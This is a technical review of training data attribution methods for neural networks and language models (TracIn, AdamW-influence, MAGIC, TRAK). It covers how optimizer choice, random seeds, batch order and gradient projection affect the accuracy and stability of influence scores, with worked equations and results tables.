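For the two copies, the second has gradient $(-1, -2)$ and no later steps, so its embedding is $(-0.1, -0.2)$. The first has gradient $(-2, -4)$, and the dot product of the two gradients is 10. Its embedding is therefore $(-0.2, -0.4) - 0.1 \times 10 \times (-0.1, -0.2) = (-0.1, -0.2)$. The two copies get the same score, as they should. (The replacement for the Hessian happens to be exact here, because the error at the second step is $-1$.)

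In practice, Wang and colleagues compress gradients as they save them during training and treat each layer separately, ignoring correlations between layers. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters trained on 1% of the Pile, computing the embeddings was about 16 times as fast as the corresponding step of LoGRA, which must recompute every training example's gradient on the final model. Both methods stored about 170 gigabytes.

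The embeddings also show how influence depends on timing. After adjusting for the learning rate, Wang and colleagues found that the batches at the start of the Pythia run had a large average influence on the final model. Influence then dropped and stayed low for a long time before rising gradually towards the end. They attribute the late rise to later batches having had less time to lose their effect. The earliest batches also lose much of their effect, but their gradients were so large that a lot remains.

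As a test, the same model was trained on batches chosen because their gradients were similar to those of validation data. Choosing batches this way only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout training, with less than a fifth of the computation. Choosing them this way only in the first 4% of training gave about half of the benefit.

In another run, GPT-2 trained for three epochs on Wikipedia text, and the query was identical to a training passage about a military video game. After the first epoch, a passage about the history of war scored higher than the matching passage, which the model had trained on during the period of low influence. After the second and third epochs, the matching passage ranked first. TracIn could not reproduce this change if it ignored how later training altered that passage's effect.

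Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* that compressing the gradients makes the embeddings noticeably less accurate. Their method, Diff-In, adds up the changes in an example's influence from one training step to the next. It estimates Hessian-vector products from the difference between gradients at two nearby points, so it needs only ordinary gradients. In one test, they used Diff-In to remove the effect of corrupted examples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy came within 2.4 percentage points of that of a model retrained without those examples.

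### Three kinds of error

SGD-influence and the embeddings both assume that SGD trained the model. Deng and colleagues measured how much this assumption costs, and how much error remains after correcting it. They divide the difference between a score and the single-run leave-one-out effect into three parts:

- Config-level error arises when the formula doesn't match the actual training procedure. The batches, their order and the learning rates are easy to replay from a log, so the main source is the wrong optimizer.
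- Algorithm-level error comes from approximations in the calculation, mainly from treating each parameter update as linear.
- System-level error comes from rounding and from the small random variations of graphics processors. It affects retraining too, and Deng and colleagues found it to be small.

To correct the optimizer, they derived AdamW-influence. Under SGD, removing an example changes only the parameters. Under AdamW, it also changes the running averages $m$ and $v$, and these changes go on to affect later steps. AdamW-influence therefore follows all three. Write $\dot w$, $\dot m$ and $\dot v$ for the rates at which they change as we gradually remove the example, and $G_t$ for the batch gradient. At the step that used the example, $\dot G_s = -g_s(z)/b$. At every later step, $\dot G_t = H_t \dot w_t$, because the batch's gradient changes only through the parameters. Leaving out $\epsilon$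 and the corrections for starting at zero, the rest follows from differentiating AdamW's update rule:

$$\dot m_t = \dot m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\big(\dot G_t - \dot m_{t-1}\big), \qquad \dot v_t = \dot v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\big(2\,G_t\,\dot G_t - \dot v_{t-1}\big)$$

$$\dot w_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\dot w_t - \eta_t\left(\frac{\dot m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} - \frac{m_t\,\dot v_t}{2\,v_t^{3/2}}\right)$$

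where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. The $\dot m_t$ term includes the part of the example's gradient that momentum delivers after its own step, which one-step Adam scores leave out. The $\dot v_t$ term accounts for its effect on the divisors.

Under AdamW, an example's effect also fades faster in steep directions than in flat ones, but the difference is smaller. If a parameter's second moment is proportional to its curvature, then $\kappa/\sqrt{v}$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa}$, so a hundredfold difference in curvature produces only a tenfold difference in how fast the effect fades.

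A backward pass like the one used for the embeddings computes AdamW-influence for all training examples at once, but it takes about three times as much memory and computation. For larger models, Deng and colleagues restrict the calculation to random subsets of parameters and average the results.

### How accurate the corrected scores are

The next table gives each formula's rank correlation with the single-run leave-one-out effect. The baseline is Wang and colleagues' efficient version of SGD-influence, not TracIn, so both formulas include the later steps and the comparison shows only the benefit of using the right optimizer. AdamW trained all the models:

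| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
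| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence scored better in every row of the table, but some of its scores were still low. For the simple network at a learning rate of 0.001, Adam's default, it reached only 0.205. The largest relative gain was from 0.015 to 0.090, and both of those scores are almost useless.

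A reverse test confirms that the influence method needs to match the optimizer used in training. When SGD trained the simple network at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

A user who knows only that the formula matches the optimizer can't tell, without retraining, whether the correlation is closer to 0.2 or 0.8. It depends heavily on the learning rate and the length of the remaining run. A higher learning rate moves the parameters further at each step, which makes the linear approximation worse, and a longer run gives the errors more steps to build up. With GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the number of training passages, which raised the number of steps from 48 to 96, lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

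In the MNIST runs, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when the batch came near the end of training, even at the highest of the three learning rates tested. It ranked examples in early batches much less accurately. Since none of the runs in the table lasted 100 steps, the results give little reason to trust such scores over a full pretraining run, which can take more than 100,000 steps.

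### Predicting the error of a single score

Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. They call it an error proxy. For parameter $i$, the new error at step $t$ is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert \dot w_t \rVert^2}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}} + \frac{\big[H_t \dot w_t\big]_i^2}{v_{t,i}}\right)$$

and the proxy adds up these errors over the remaining steps. The first term reflects the curvature's own change as the parameters move, and the second comes from Adam's divisor. Both contain the square of the shift that the example causes, so an example that shifts the parameters twice as far has about four times the error. Relative to the shift, the error doubles. High scores that come from large gradients are therefore the least reliable here as well, much as Liu and Yang found for influence functions.

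For two MNIST networks, each at two learning rates, the proxy's rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89. The proxy estimates how far the predicted parameters are from the true ones, but not in which direction, so it can indicate that a score may be unreliable but can't correct it. An error in the parameters may also hardly matter for a particular query.

### Looking a few steps ahead

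If errors accumulate with every step, it may be better not to follow an example's effect to the end of training. To test this, Deng and colleagues drew a set of candidates at each training step, estimated how much each one would lower the validation loss $K$ steps later, and trained on the best of them. With $K = 0$, the score covers only the immediate effect, as in gradient tracing. A larger $K$ captures more of how later training changes that effect, but also adds approximation error.

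For the simple MNIST network, the best of four horizons was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. This fits the error analysis, because the linear approximation holds for more steps when each step is smaller. The best horizon at the lowest learning rate may be even longer, since 25 steps was the longest tested.

They compared this with offline selection, which scores every example over a completed run and then trains a new model on the best ones. The next table shows the perplexity of Llama 3.2-1B on questions about a passage (lower is better). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices. The online methods looked two steps ahead:

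| Selection method | Full, 50% kept | Full, 80% kept | LoRA, 50% kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD-influence, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Deng and colleagues tested TracIn only in this experiment, where it did worst in all four columns. The fairest comparison is with offline AdamW-influence, but unlike TracIn, that method both follows the later steps and uses the right optimizer, so the table can't show how much each change contributed.

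Online AdamW-influence did best throughout, although when 80% of the data was kept, its lead over the offline version was smaller than the reported margins of error. Deng and colleagues attribute the lead to the shorter horizon, and they note that offline selection can still do better when the learning rate is low or training is short. Offline selection is also limited because its scores describe the run that produced them, and the new model, trained on different data, takes a different path.

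## How batch order and random seeds change the scores

A recorded training run is only one of many that the same data could have produced. With a different random seed, the model would have started from different parameters and seen the examples in a different order, so the same training example would have had a different score for the same query.

### Where the randomness comes from

A gradient depends on the model's current parameters, so anything that changes the parameters changes the TracIn score. The random seed sets the initial parameters. In the worked example from the first section, they were $a = 1$, $b = 0$, and the dot product of the training and query gradients was 20. If they are $a = 2$, $b = 0$ instead, the model predicts 2 for the training example, whose target is 3, and 6 for the query, whose target is 5. The gradients become $(-1, -2)$ and $(3, 1)$, and their dot product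 is $-5$, so the training example changes from a proponent to an opponent.

The shuffle determines when training uses each example. If SGD trains on two identical copies of the training example, one per step with a step size of 0.1, TracIn gives the first copy a score of 2 and the second a score of 0.5, because the first step halves both errors. Swapping the copies swaps their scores. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) reports a similar effect in a small network trained on part of MNIST. The experiment changed only the order of the first two images of one class. The first image had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

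TracInCP evaluates every example at the same checkpoints, so an example's score doesn't depend directly on when training used it. Pruthi and colleagues call this, in a sense, an improvement on the idealized score, since another run would have used another order. But the order still affects the parameters saved at each checkpoint, and the choice of checkpoints also affects the scores. Pruthi and colleagues advise against checkpoints from the start of training, when the loss fluctuates, and from after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. They warn that using the final checkpoint alone could give noisy scores. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of the run agreed better with step-by-step TracIn than the last one did.

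The TracIn paper also mentions "significant noise" in influence scores on MNIST and says that lower learning rates and larger batches reduced it. This remark almost certainly concerns influence functions, which the paper used as a baseline, rather than TracIn. It directly follows the description of a randomized approximation of influence functions, and it describes the scores as estimates of the tiny effect of excluding one example.

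Uneven gradient scales probably make the scores less stable. If a few parameters account for nearly all of the score's variance, a change in their gradients can reorder the whole ranking.

### Who gets credit for an interaction

Suppose SGD uses example $y$ at one step and example $z$ at the next, both with step size $\eta$. The step on $y$ changes the gradients of $z$ and of the query $z'$, so $z$'s TracIn term becomes approximately

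$$\eta\, g(z) \cdot g(z') \;-\; \eta^2 \big[\, g(y)^\top H' g(z) + g(y)^\top H_z\, g(z') \,\big]$$

All gradients here are taken before the step on $y$, $H'$ is the Hessian of the query's loss, and $H_z$ is the Hessian of $z$'s loss. If $z$ came first, its term would be $\eta\, g(z) \cdot g(z')$. TracIn therefore assigns the interaction to whichever example comes later. For the two copies, the bracket equals 200, so the formula predicts that the later copy's score will fall from 2 to 0. It falls to 0.5 instead, because the step is too large for the approximation to be accurate.

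If $y$ and $z$ are in the same batch of $b$ examples, $z$'s first-order term under SGD doesn't contain $y$'s gradient, so $y$ has no effect on $z$'s credit for that step. But the actual change in the query's loss includes interactions between batchmates. Each pair adds

$$-\frac{\eta^2}{b^2}\, g(y)^\top H' g(z)$$

to the drop in the query's loss. TracIn leaves this out, so neither example gets any credit or blame for it.

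In the two-example batch from the first section, the original example has gradient $(-2, -4)$ and its companion has gradient $(1, 0)$. At a step size of 0.1, TracIn scores them 1.0 and $-0.3$, which add up to 0.7, while the true drop in the query's loss is 0.639. The examples' own curvature terms lower the drop by 0.136 in total, and their interaction raises it by 0.075. The interaction raises it because the two examples move the query's prediction in opposite directions, so curvature reduces the drop by less. The second-order scores in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* would split the 0.075 equally between the two examples.

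This corrects only the immediate effect of the step. The batch also determines the parameters at the next step, so an example's batchmates affect every later gradient in the run. A new shuffle changes all of these effects.

### One recorded run or training in general

Whether this variation counts as noise depends on what the user wants to know. Someone investigating why a particular model reproduced a private address needs to know what happened in that model's training run, so averaging over other batch orders would describe models that nobody trained. An engineer who wants to remove harmful documents before training the next model can't know its batch order in advance, so for that engineer, effects that depend on the order are noise.

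Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the difference precise. Let $f$ be the query's loss after training on a particular dataset, and let $\hat f$ be a method's prediction of it. Averaged over random seeds and batch orders, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from the randomness of training and is the same for every method. Fixing the initialization and the batch order makes the second term zero, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

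The MAGIC method differentiates through every update of the recorded training run. To test it, researchers removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained with the same randomness, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods, and 0.97 for a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter language model.

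However, scores that are accurate for one run may be useless for choosing the next run's data. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to small language models learning arithmetic. Over four stretches of 100 training steps, MAGIC's scores predicted the results of retraining with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. But its rankings of the same blocks of text had correlations of only $-0.01$ to 0.09 across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. Gradient dot products from a single checkpoint did not predict the results of retraining even for the recorded run, with correlations near zero.

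TracInCP doesn't fully answer either question. It can't reconstruct the recorded run exactly because it ignores the order in which that run used the examples. It also doesn't average over other runs, since all its checkpoints come from the recorded one.

Measuring average effects directly takes many runs. Suppose removing a document raises the query's loss by 0.01 on average, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. With unrelated seeds, it would take about 800 pairs of runs for the average difference to be twice its standard error.

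Even a precise average does not show how an example's effect varies between runs. Panda and colleagues describe two harmful examples with the same average effect. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by one point, but only in a tenth of runs. Someone who can retrain only once should probably remove the first, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* reports a small regression task in which removing one example shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs.

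### How far the rankings move

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how sensitive the scores are to randomness by changing one source of it at a time. They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 MNIST images. For each of 200 test images, they scored all the training images with two models and compared the rankings. The table also shows the overlap between the two rankings' top 10% of training images, which would be about 10% for random rankings.

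| Method | Rank correlation, new initialization | Top 10% shared | Rank correlation, new order | Top 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the example | 0.04 | 19% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Idealized TracIn | 0.69 | 55% | 0.43 | 19% |
| TracInCP | 0.83 | 56% | 0.95 | 79% |
| Dot product, final model | 0.66 | 59% | 0.77 | 82% |
| Cosine, final model | 0.87 | 55% | 0.96 | 71% |

The idealized score is far more sensitive to batch order than TracInCP, as the example with two copies suggests. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's description of all the methods as extremely sensitive fits retraining much better than TracInCP. Still, a new initialization replaced almost half of TracInCP's top 10%, which matters because most users look only at the top of a ranking.

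They argue that an example's influence depends on the model's state when training uses it. A score from one run therefore covers only the states that occurred in that run. Anyone who wants to remove examples and train a new model should use the expected score, which averages over many possible states. In their terms, TracInCP already takes a small average of this kind, but only over the checkpoints of one run.

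To test expected scores, they averaged over two separate sets of 20 models, varying both initialization and batch order. TracInCP's rank correlation between the two averages was 0.94, up from 0.75 between two single models. For the effects measured by actual retraining, averaging raised the correlation only from 0.05 to 0.13. Averaging over 20 models therefore made the scores mostly stable, but not the retraining effects that a user might want to compare them with.

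Errors in individual scores matter less when researchers add many scores together. A test released with the software library *dattri* (2024) used five models with different seeds on each of two small image tasks. The linear datamodeling scores hardly changed between seeds, except for methods that performed very badly. These scores can be stable even when rankings are not, because the linear datamodeling score sums over large subsets, where independent errors partly cancel out. Lee and colleagues also found that broad patterns held when the seed changed, even though the rankings of individual blocks did not. Across runs, worked examples and basic arithmetic facts made up a disproportionate share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks.

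### Comparing the effect of one example with the noise

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) tests whether the effect of a single training image stands out from the randomness of training. The experiments used small convolutional networks trained with Adam on either 150 images of three MNIST digits or 500 CIFAR-10 images.

The researchers trained models under two conditions. In one, only the composition of the batches varied, and in the other, the initialization varied. In each condition, they trained ten times and saved the model after each of the last five epochs, which gave 50 models. They then removed each training image in turn and produced another 50 models without it. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they tested whether removing the training image changed the average loss on the test image. They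 also tested whether the average of each attribution score differed from zero.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true average is zero, so a low value suggests a consistent effect. The table gives averages over all the pairs:

| Training data | What varied | Actual retraining | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three digits | Batches | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
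| MNIST, three digits | Initialization | 0.331 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batches | 0.487 | 0.517 | 0.236 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initialization | 0.692 | 0.587 | 0.356 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.623 instead of 0.487 for retraining on CIFAR-10 with varying batches.)

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise often hides an example's effect and that initialization contributes more noise than batch composition. Some pairs had low p-values in every experiment with a convolutional network, and they recommend relying on attribution only for pairs like these. With a vision transformer, almost no pairs met this standard. The transformer's average p-value for retraining on the three digits was 0.786, even though only the batches varied. For a sample of pairs from a network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, the average was 0.761.

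The CIFAR-10 networks are a poor guide to useful models because they classified about 99% of their training images correctly but fewer than 40% of the test images.

### What the p-values assume

The test compares each of the 50 models trained with an image to each of the 50 trained without it, and treats the resulting 2,500 differences as independent measurements. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\text{average difference}}{\sqrt{s^2 / 2500}}$$

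apart from its sign, where $s^2$ is the variance of the differences. But the differences are not independent. Each model appears in 50 of them, and the five models from one run are closely related.

If the runs with the image and the runs without it are unrelated, and the five models from each run are nearly identical, each side has effectively only ten measurements, and the formula's standard error is about 16 times too small. For an image with no effect, the p-values would then average about 0.04, whereas those from a sound test would average 0.5.

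Another problem has the opposite effect. Nguyen and colleagues paired each run that included the image with a run that excluded it but had the same starting parameters. The formula also compares runs that started from different parameters. Suppose the loss varies between starting points with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing an image always raises it by exactly 0.001. Comparing runs only within pairs would show the same increase every time, but the formula gives a standard error of 0.0028 and therefore a p-value of 0.72.

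This second problem probably affected the results. In a sound test, the p-values should average about 0.5 if no image has any effect, and less if some do, so an average of 0.692 is suspiciously high. The problem also weakens the comparison between the two conditions, because a new initialization may raise the p-values just by changing the loss a lot, even if each image's effect stays the same.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiment avoids this weakness because they always compared a model with a partner that had the same initialization. The effects of removing an image still had almost no correlation across initializations. So the effects themselves do seem to vary, at least in small networks like these, even if Nguyen and colleagues' p-values don't show by how much.

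### A stable score can still be wrong

When initialization varied on MNIST, cosine similarity had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for actual retraining. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. The test only measures whether the average cosine differs from zero. If two images of the same digit have similar gradients in every model, their p-value will be low even if removing one image doesn't affect the prediction for the other.

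In the MNIST experiment reported in most detail, no method's average score correlated with the average effect of retraining. The correlation was higher for low-noise pairs, but still weak. The scores agreed much better with the effect of one additional training step on the example, which is closer to what a gradient measures.

The lack of correlation is partly due to noise in the averages from retraining. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's MNIST experiment, two such averages, each over 20 models, had a rank correlation of only 0.13. Even scores that matched the true average effects exactly would be expected to have a correlation of about 0.36, the square root of 0.13, with either average.

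Their test with planted examples avoids a noisy retraining target. They added a small trigger to some training images, gave those images the wrong label, and checked whether the scores identified them as the cause of errors on test images with the same trigger. With handwritten letters, TracIn and cosine similarity found the planted images, but the final model's dot product did not. Averaging the dot product over several models made it very stable but did not make it find the cause. On clean data from the same collection, two averages over separate sets of 20 models had a rank correlation of 0.98.

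### When the model generates its own training data

Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness because the model learns from responses it generates during training. A new seed therefore changes the training data as well as its order. In the GRPO method, the model generates several responses to each prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in this setting with BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", using a short supervised warm-up followed by 1,000 steps of GRPO. In the first 200 steps, some responses containing "QZXBT" received a bonus, and the task was to find these rewarded responses. In similar earlier runs, retraining without the rewarded responses had weakened the behavior on all three seeds,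 while removing random responses had no effect.

Each method ranked all the responses. The table shows what share of the rewarded responses appeared at the top, in a list as long as the number of rewarded responses:

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the behavior's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracInCP | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
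| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance, although it uses no information about the behavior. On two of the three seeds, it beat every method that did use such information.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, that group contributes no gradient. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps with rewarded responses tended to have larger gradients. When Nautiyal considered only the early steps with nonzero gradients, every method did about as well as chance, because all the responses in a step shared one gradient and no method could distinguish them.

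A finer test computed a separate gradient for each response. It used new responses generated from the step-100 checkpoint, because the training logs hadn't kept the original text. By that step, most responses contained "QZXBT", and those that didn't were unusual for the model. A baseline that measured only the probability the model assigned to each response did at least as well as any gradient method on the same sample.

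After a correction for this, the results depended on the seed. The next table shows how often a response with "QZXBT" ranked above one without it from the same group, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
| Gradient size | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

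Seed 1 alone suggests that direction works and size doesn't, while seed 0 suggests the reverse. But part of this difference may come from sampling the responses rather than from training. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the same seed 1 checkpoint, the result for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526. The new result is below the original confidence interval, which reflected only variation within one set of responses. With at most two sets of responses per checkpoint, the experiment can't separate the effect of the training seed from the effect of sampling.

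One result did hold on all three seeds. The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone had a positive cosine similarity with the gradient of the behavior in real responses (0.23, 0.11 and 0.30). These tokens contribute only a small part of a whole response's gradient, so Nautiyal suggests scoring parts of a response separately. A behavior such as flattery could be much harder to trace than one made-up word, because it may be spread over many words.

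## Reducing the noise

Each remedy in this section addresses one source of noise. Extra checkpoints from one training run can't remove noise from the random seed, because they all share the same seed. Averaging over many runs can remove it, but doesn't correct the bias toward large gradients.

### Choosing checkpoints

TracInCP estimates a sum over thousands of training steps from a few saved checkpoints. Checkpoints saved after convergence add little to the sum, because gradients shrink as the model fits its data. If the probability that a two-class classifier gives the correct label rises from 50% to 99% for both the training example and the query, each gradient shrinks by a factor of about 50 and their dot product by about 2,500. The gradients that stay large come mostly from examples the model still gets wrong, and these examples can dominate a ranking that uses only the final checkpoint.

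When dot products shrink during training, evenly spaced checkpoints contribute very unequally to the score. Suppose the dot products halve every ten epochs, and a run of 100 epochs has a checkpoint every 20 epochs. The first of the five checkpoints then supplies 75% of the score, so using all five is not much better than using one.

Pruthi and colleagues advise taking checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, and more of them where it falls fastest. An SGD step along the batch gradient $G$ lowers the batch's loss by about $\eta \lVert G \rVert^2$. At a given learning rate, the loss therefore falls fastest where gradients are large, and these parts of training contribute most to TracIn's sum.

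In a test on MNIST with 100 test images, TracInCP's scores correlated better with those from step-by-step TracIn when its checkpoints came from periods of fast-falling loss than when the same number were evenly spaced. Adding checkpoints also helped more when they came from these periods. Both sets of scores came from the same training run, so the test only shows how well a few checkpoints can replace the full record of training steps. When Park and colleagues evaluated TracIn against retrained models, using more epochs brought little improvement.

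### Averaging over several runs

If a score has variance $\sigma^2$ across random seeds, the average over $M$ independent runs has variance $\sigma^2/M$. Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred runs. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance falls more slowly:

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

This variance never drops below $\rho\sigma^2$, however large $M$ is. The formula applies to checkpoints from a single run, which share an initialization and a batch order. With $\rho = 0.5$, a hundred such checkpoints leave a variance of $0.505\sigma^2$, slightly worse than two independent runs. Five runs with 20 checkpoints each would leave $0.105\sigma^2$.

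TRAK depends heavily on averaging over models. On CIFAR-2, its linear datamodeling score was 0.096 with one model, 0.203 with five and about 0.5 with a hundred. A version that used only the last layer scored 0.006 with one model and 0.198 with a hundred. Park and colleagues justify the averaging by noting that the training data can't explain differences between models trained on the same data with different seeds.

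They also train each model on a random half of the data. If an example has a duplicate, that half often includes only one of the two copies, so that copy's effect can be detected.

Training a hundred models is expensive, so they tried replacing some of the runs with extra checkpoints. Each row of this table uses 100 checkpoints on CIFAR-10:

| Independent runs | Checkpoints per run | Linear datamodeling score |
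|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.329 |
| 6 | about 17 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.355 |

Five runs gave 93% of the full score with a twentieth of the training. Stopping each run early also saves computation, but it lowers accuracy more than using fewer runs does. In another test with a hundred models, the score was 0.100 after one epoch of training, 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25.

For TracIn, averaging the dot products is the same as averaging the scores. TRAK also inverts a matrix, so the order of operations changes the result. On CIFAR-2, averaging the models' dot products and then applying TRAK's formula gave 0.120, while applying the formula to each model and then averaging gave 0.499. Park and colleagues conclude that separate models contain partly different information, which would mean that averaging does more than cancel noise.

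Averaging over a hundred models did little for TracIn, which scored 0.056 on CIFAR-2. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues compared each method with datamodels, which estimate every example's effect directly from up to 300,000 models trained on random subsets of the data. The rank correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with a hundred models and 0.00 for TracIn.

A user who cares about one particular model can avoid seed noise by fixing the initialization and the data order, as MAGIC does. But Lee and colleagues note that the calculation carries one running quantity through every step without rescaling it, so over a full training run it grows too large for the computer to represent. Their scores therefore apply only to a chosen stretch of training.

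### Effects on the spread of outcomes

Averaging over runs gives only the mean effect of each training example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* instead takes the whole distribution of outcomes as the prediction target. Training repeatedly on the same data with different seeds produces a distribution of losses on the query, and repeating this without example $z$ produces another. The distributional influence of $z$ is a measure of the difference between the two distributions.

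One possible measure is the change in the mean, and another is the change in the variance. A third is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions it is

$$\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose the query's loss averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Removing example A raises the average to 1.1 and leaves the spread alone, a distance of 0.1. Removing example B leaves the average alone and raises the standard deviation to 0.5, a distance of 0.3. By mean effect, A matters and B doesn't matter at all, while by Wasserstein distance B matters three times as much.

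Estimating these quantities doesn't require retraining without each example. One trains several models on the full data, follows the example's effect through each recorded run, and predicts what that model's loss would have been without it. If $L$ is a run's loss and $e$ the predicted change, the new variance is

$$\text{Var}(L + e) = \text{Var}(L) + 2\,\text{Cov}(L, e) + \text{Var}(e)$$

An example can change the spread of the loss across runs even if its average effect is zero. For instance, removing it might raise the loss in runs where the loss is already high and lower it in the others. Storing only the average score loses this information.

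On a small regression task about concrete strength, the predicted distributions were closer than the original distribution to those of retrained models. On MNIST, the method found training images whose removal was predicted to make a measurement vary less between runs without changing its average much, and retraining confirmed this.

The ordinary linear datamodeling score uses outputs averaged over seeds, so it tests only how well a method ranks mean effects. The paper proposes versions of the metric for variance and Wasserstein distance, which ranked the data somewhat differently in preliminary tests.

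### Noise from compressing the gradients

Even with a fixed model, scores can contain random error, because most methods for large models compress the gradients by random projection. Let $P$ be a matrix with $K$ rows of independent normal entries, each with mean zero and variance $1/K$. The dot product of two compressed gradients $Pg$ and $Pg'$ equals $g \cdot g'$ on average over possible matrices, and its variance is

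$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2 \lVert g' \rVert^2 + (g \cdot g')^2}{K}$$

Multiplying one row of $P$ by each gradient gives two normal random variables with variances $\lVert g \rVert^2/K$ and $\lVert g' \rVert^2/K$ and covariance $(g \cdot g')/K$. The variance of their product is the product of their variances plus the squared covariance. Adding these variances over the $K$ independent rows gives the formula.

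The error depends on the full length of both gradients, so parameters with large gradients can add noise as well as dominate the scores. Suppose a training example and a query each have a gradient of length 1 in a model's small-gradient parameters, with a dot product of 0.5. In the large-gradient parameters, each gradient has length 10, but the two are at right angles and add nothing to the dot product. The exact score is 0.5 with or without those parameters.

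With $K = 4{,}096$ dimensions, projecting only the small-gradient parameters adds an error with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.25/4096} \approx 0.017$. Projecting all the parameters includes the large-gradient ones, which contribute nothing to the score but raise the squared lengths from 1 to 101. The standard deviation then becomes $101/64 \approx 1.58$, about three times the score. Reducing it to 0.017 again would take about 33 million dimensions.

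Rescaling before projection prevents this by shrinking the large gradients first. Learned group weights can prevent it only if the software projects each group separately.

Projection error is easy to overlook because the software normally uses one projection matrix for the whole dataset, so it repeats the same error every time. Averaging over several matrices reduces this error just as a larger $K$ would. TRAK draws a new matrix for each model, so averaging over models reduces both seed noise and projection noise.

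If every gradient has length 1, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions and 0.004 for 65,536. Suppose a search covers 19.6 million sentences and the unrelated ones all have a true cosine of zero. An example with a true cosine of 0.05 would then rank below about 13,000 unrelated sentences with 4,096 dimensions and below almost none with 65,536.

Mathematical guarantees that cover every pair at once are much looser. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026), which presents a tool for recording gradients during training, derives a maximum error of about 0.21 for all pairs among 100,000 examples at 4,096 dimensions. Nautiyal calls this a 21% distortion, but for gradients of length 1 it is an absolute error in the cosine, so it could completely hide a true cosine of 0.05.

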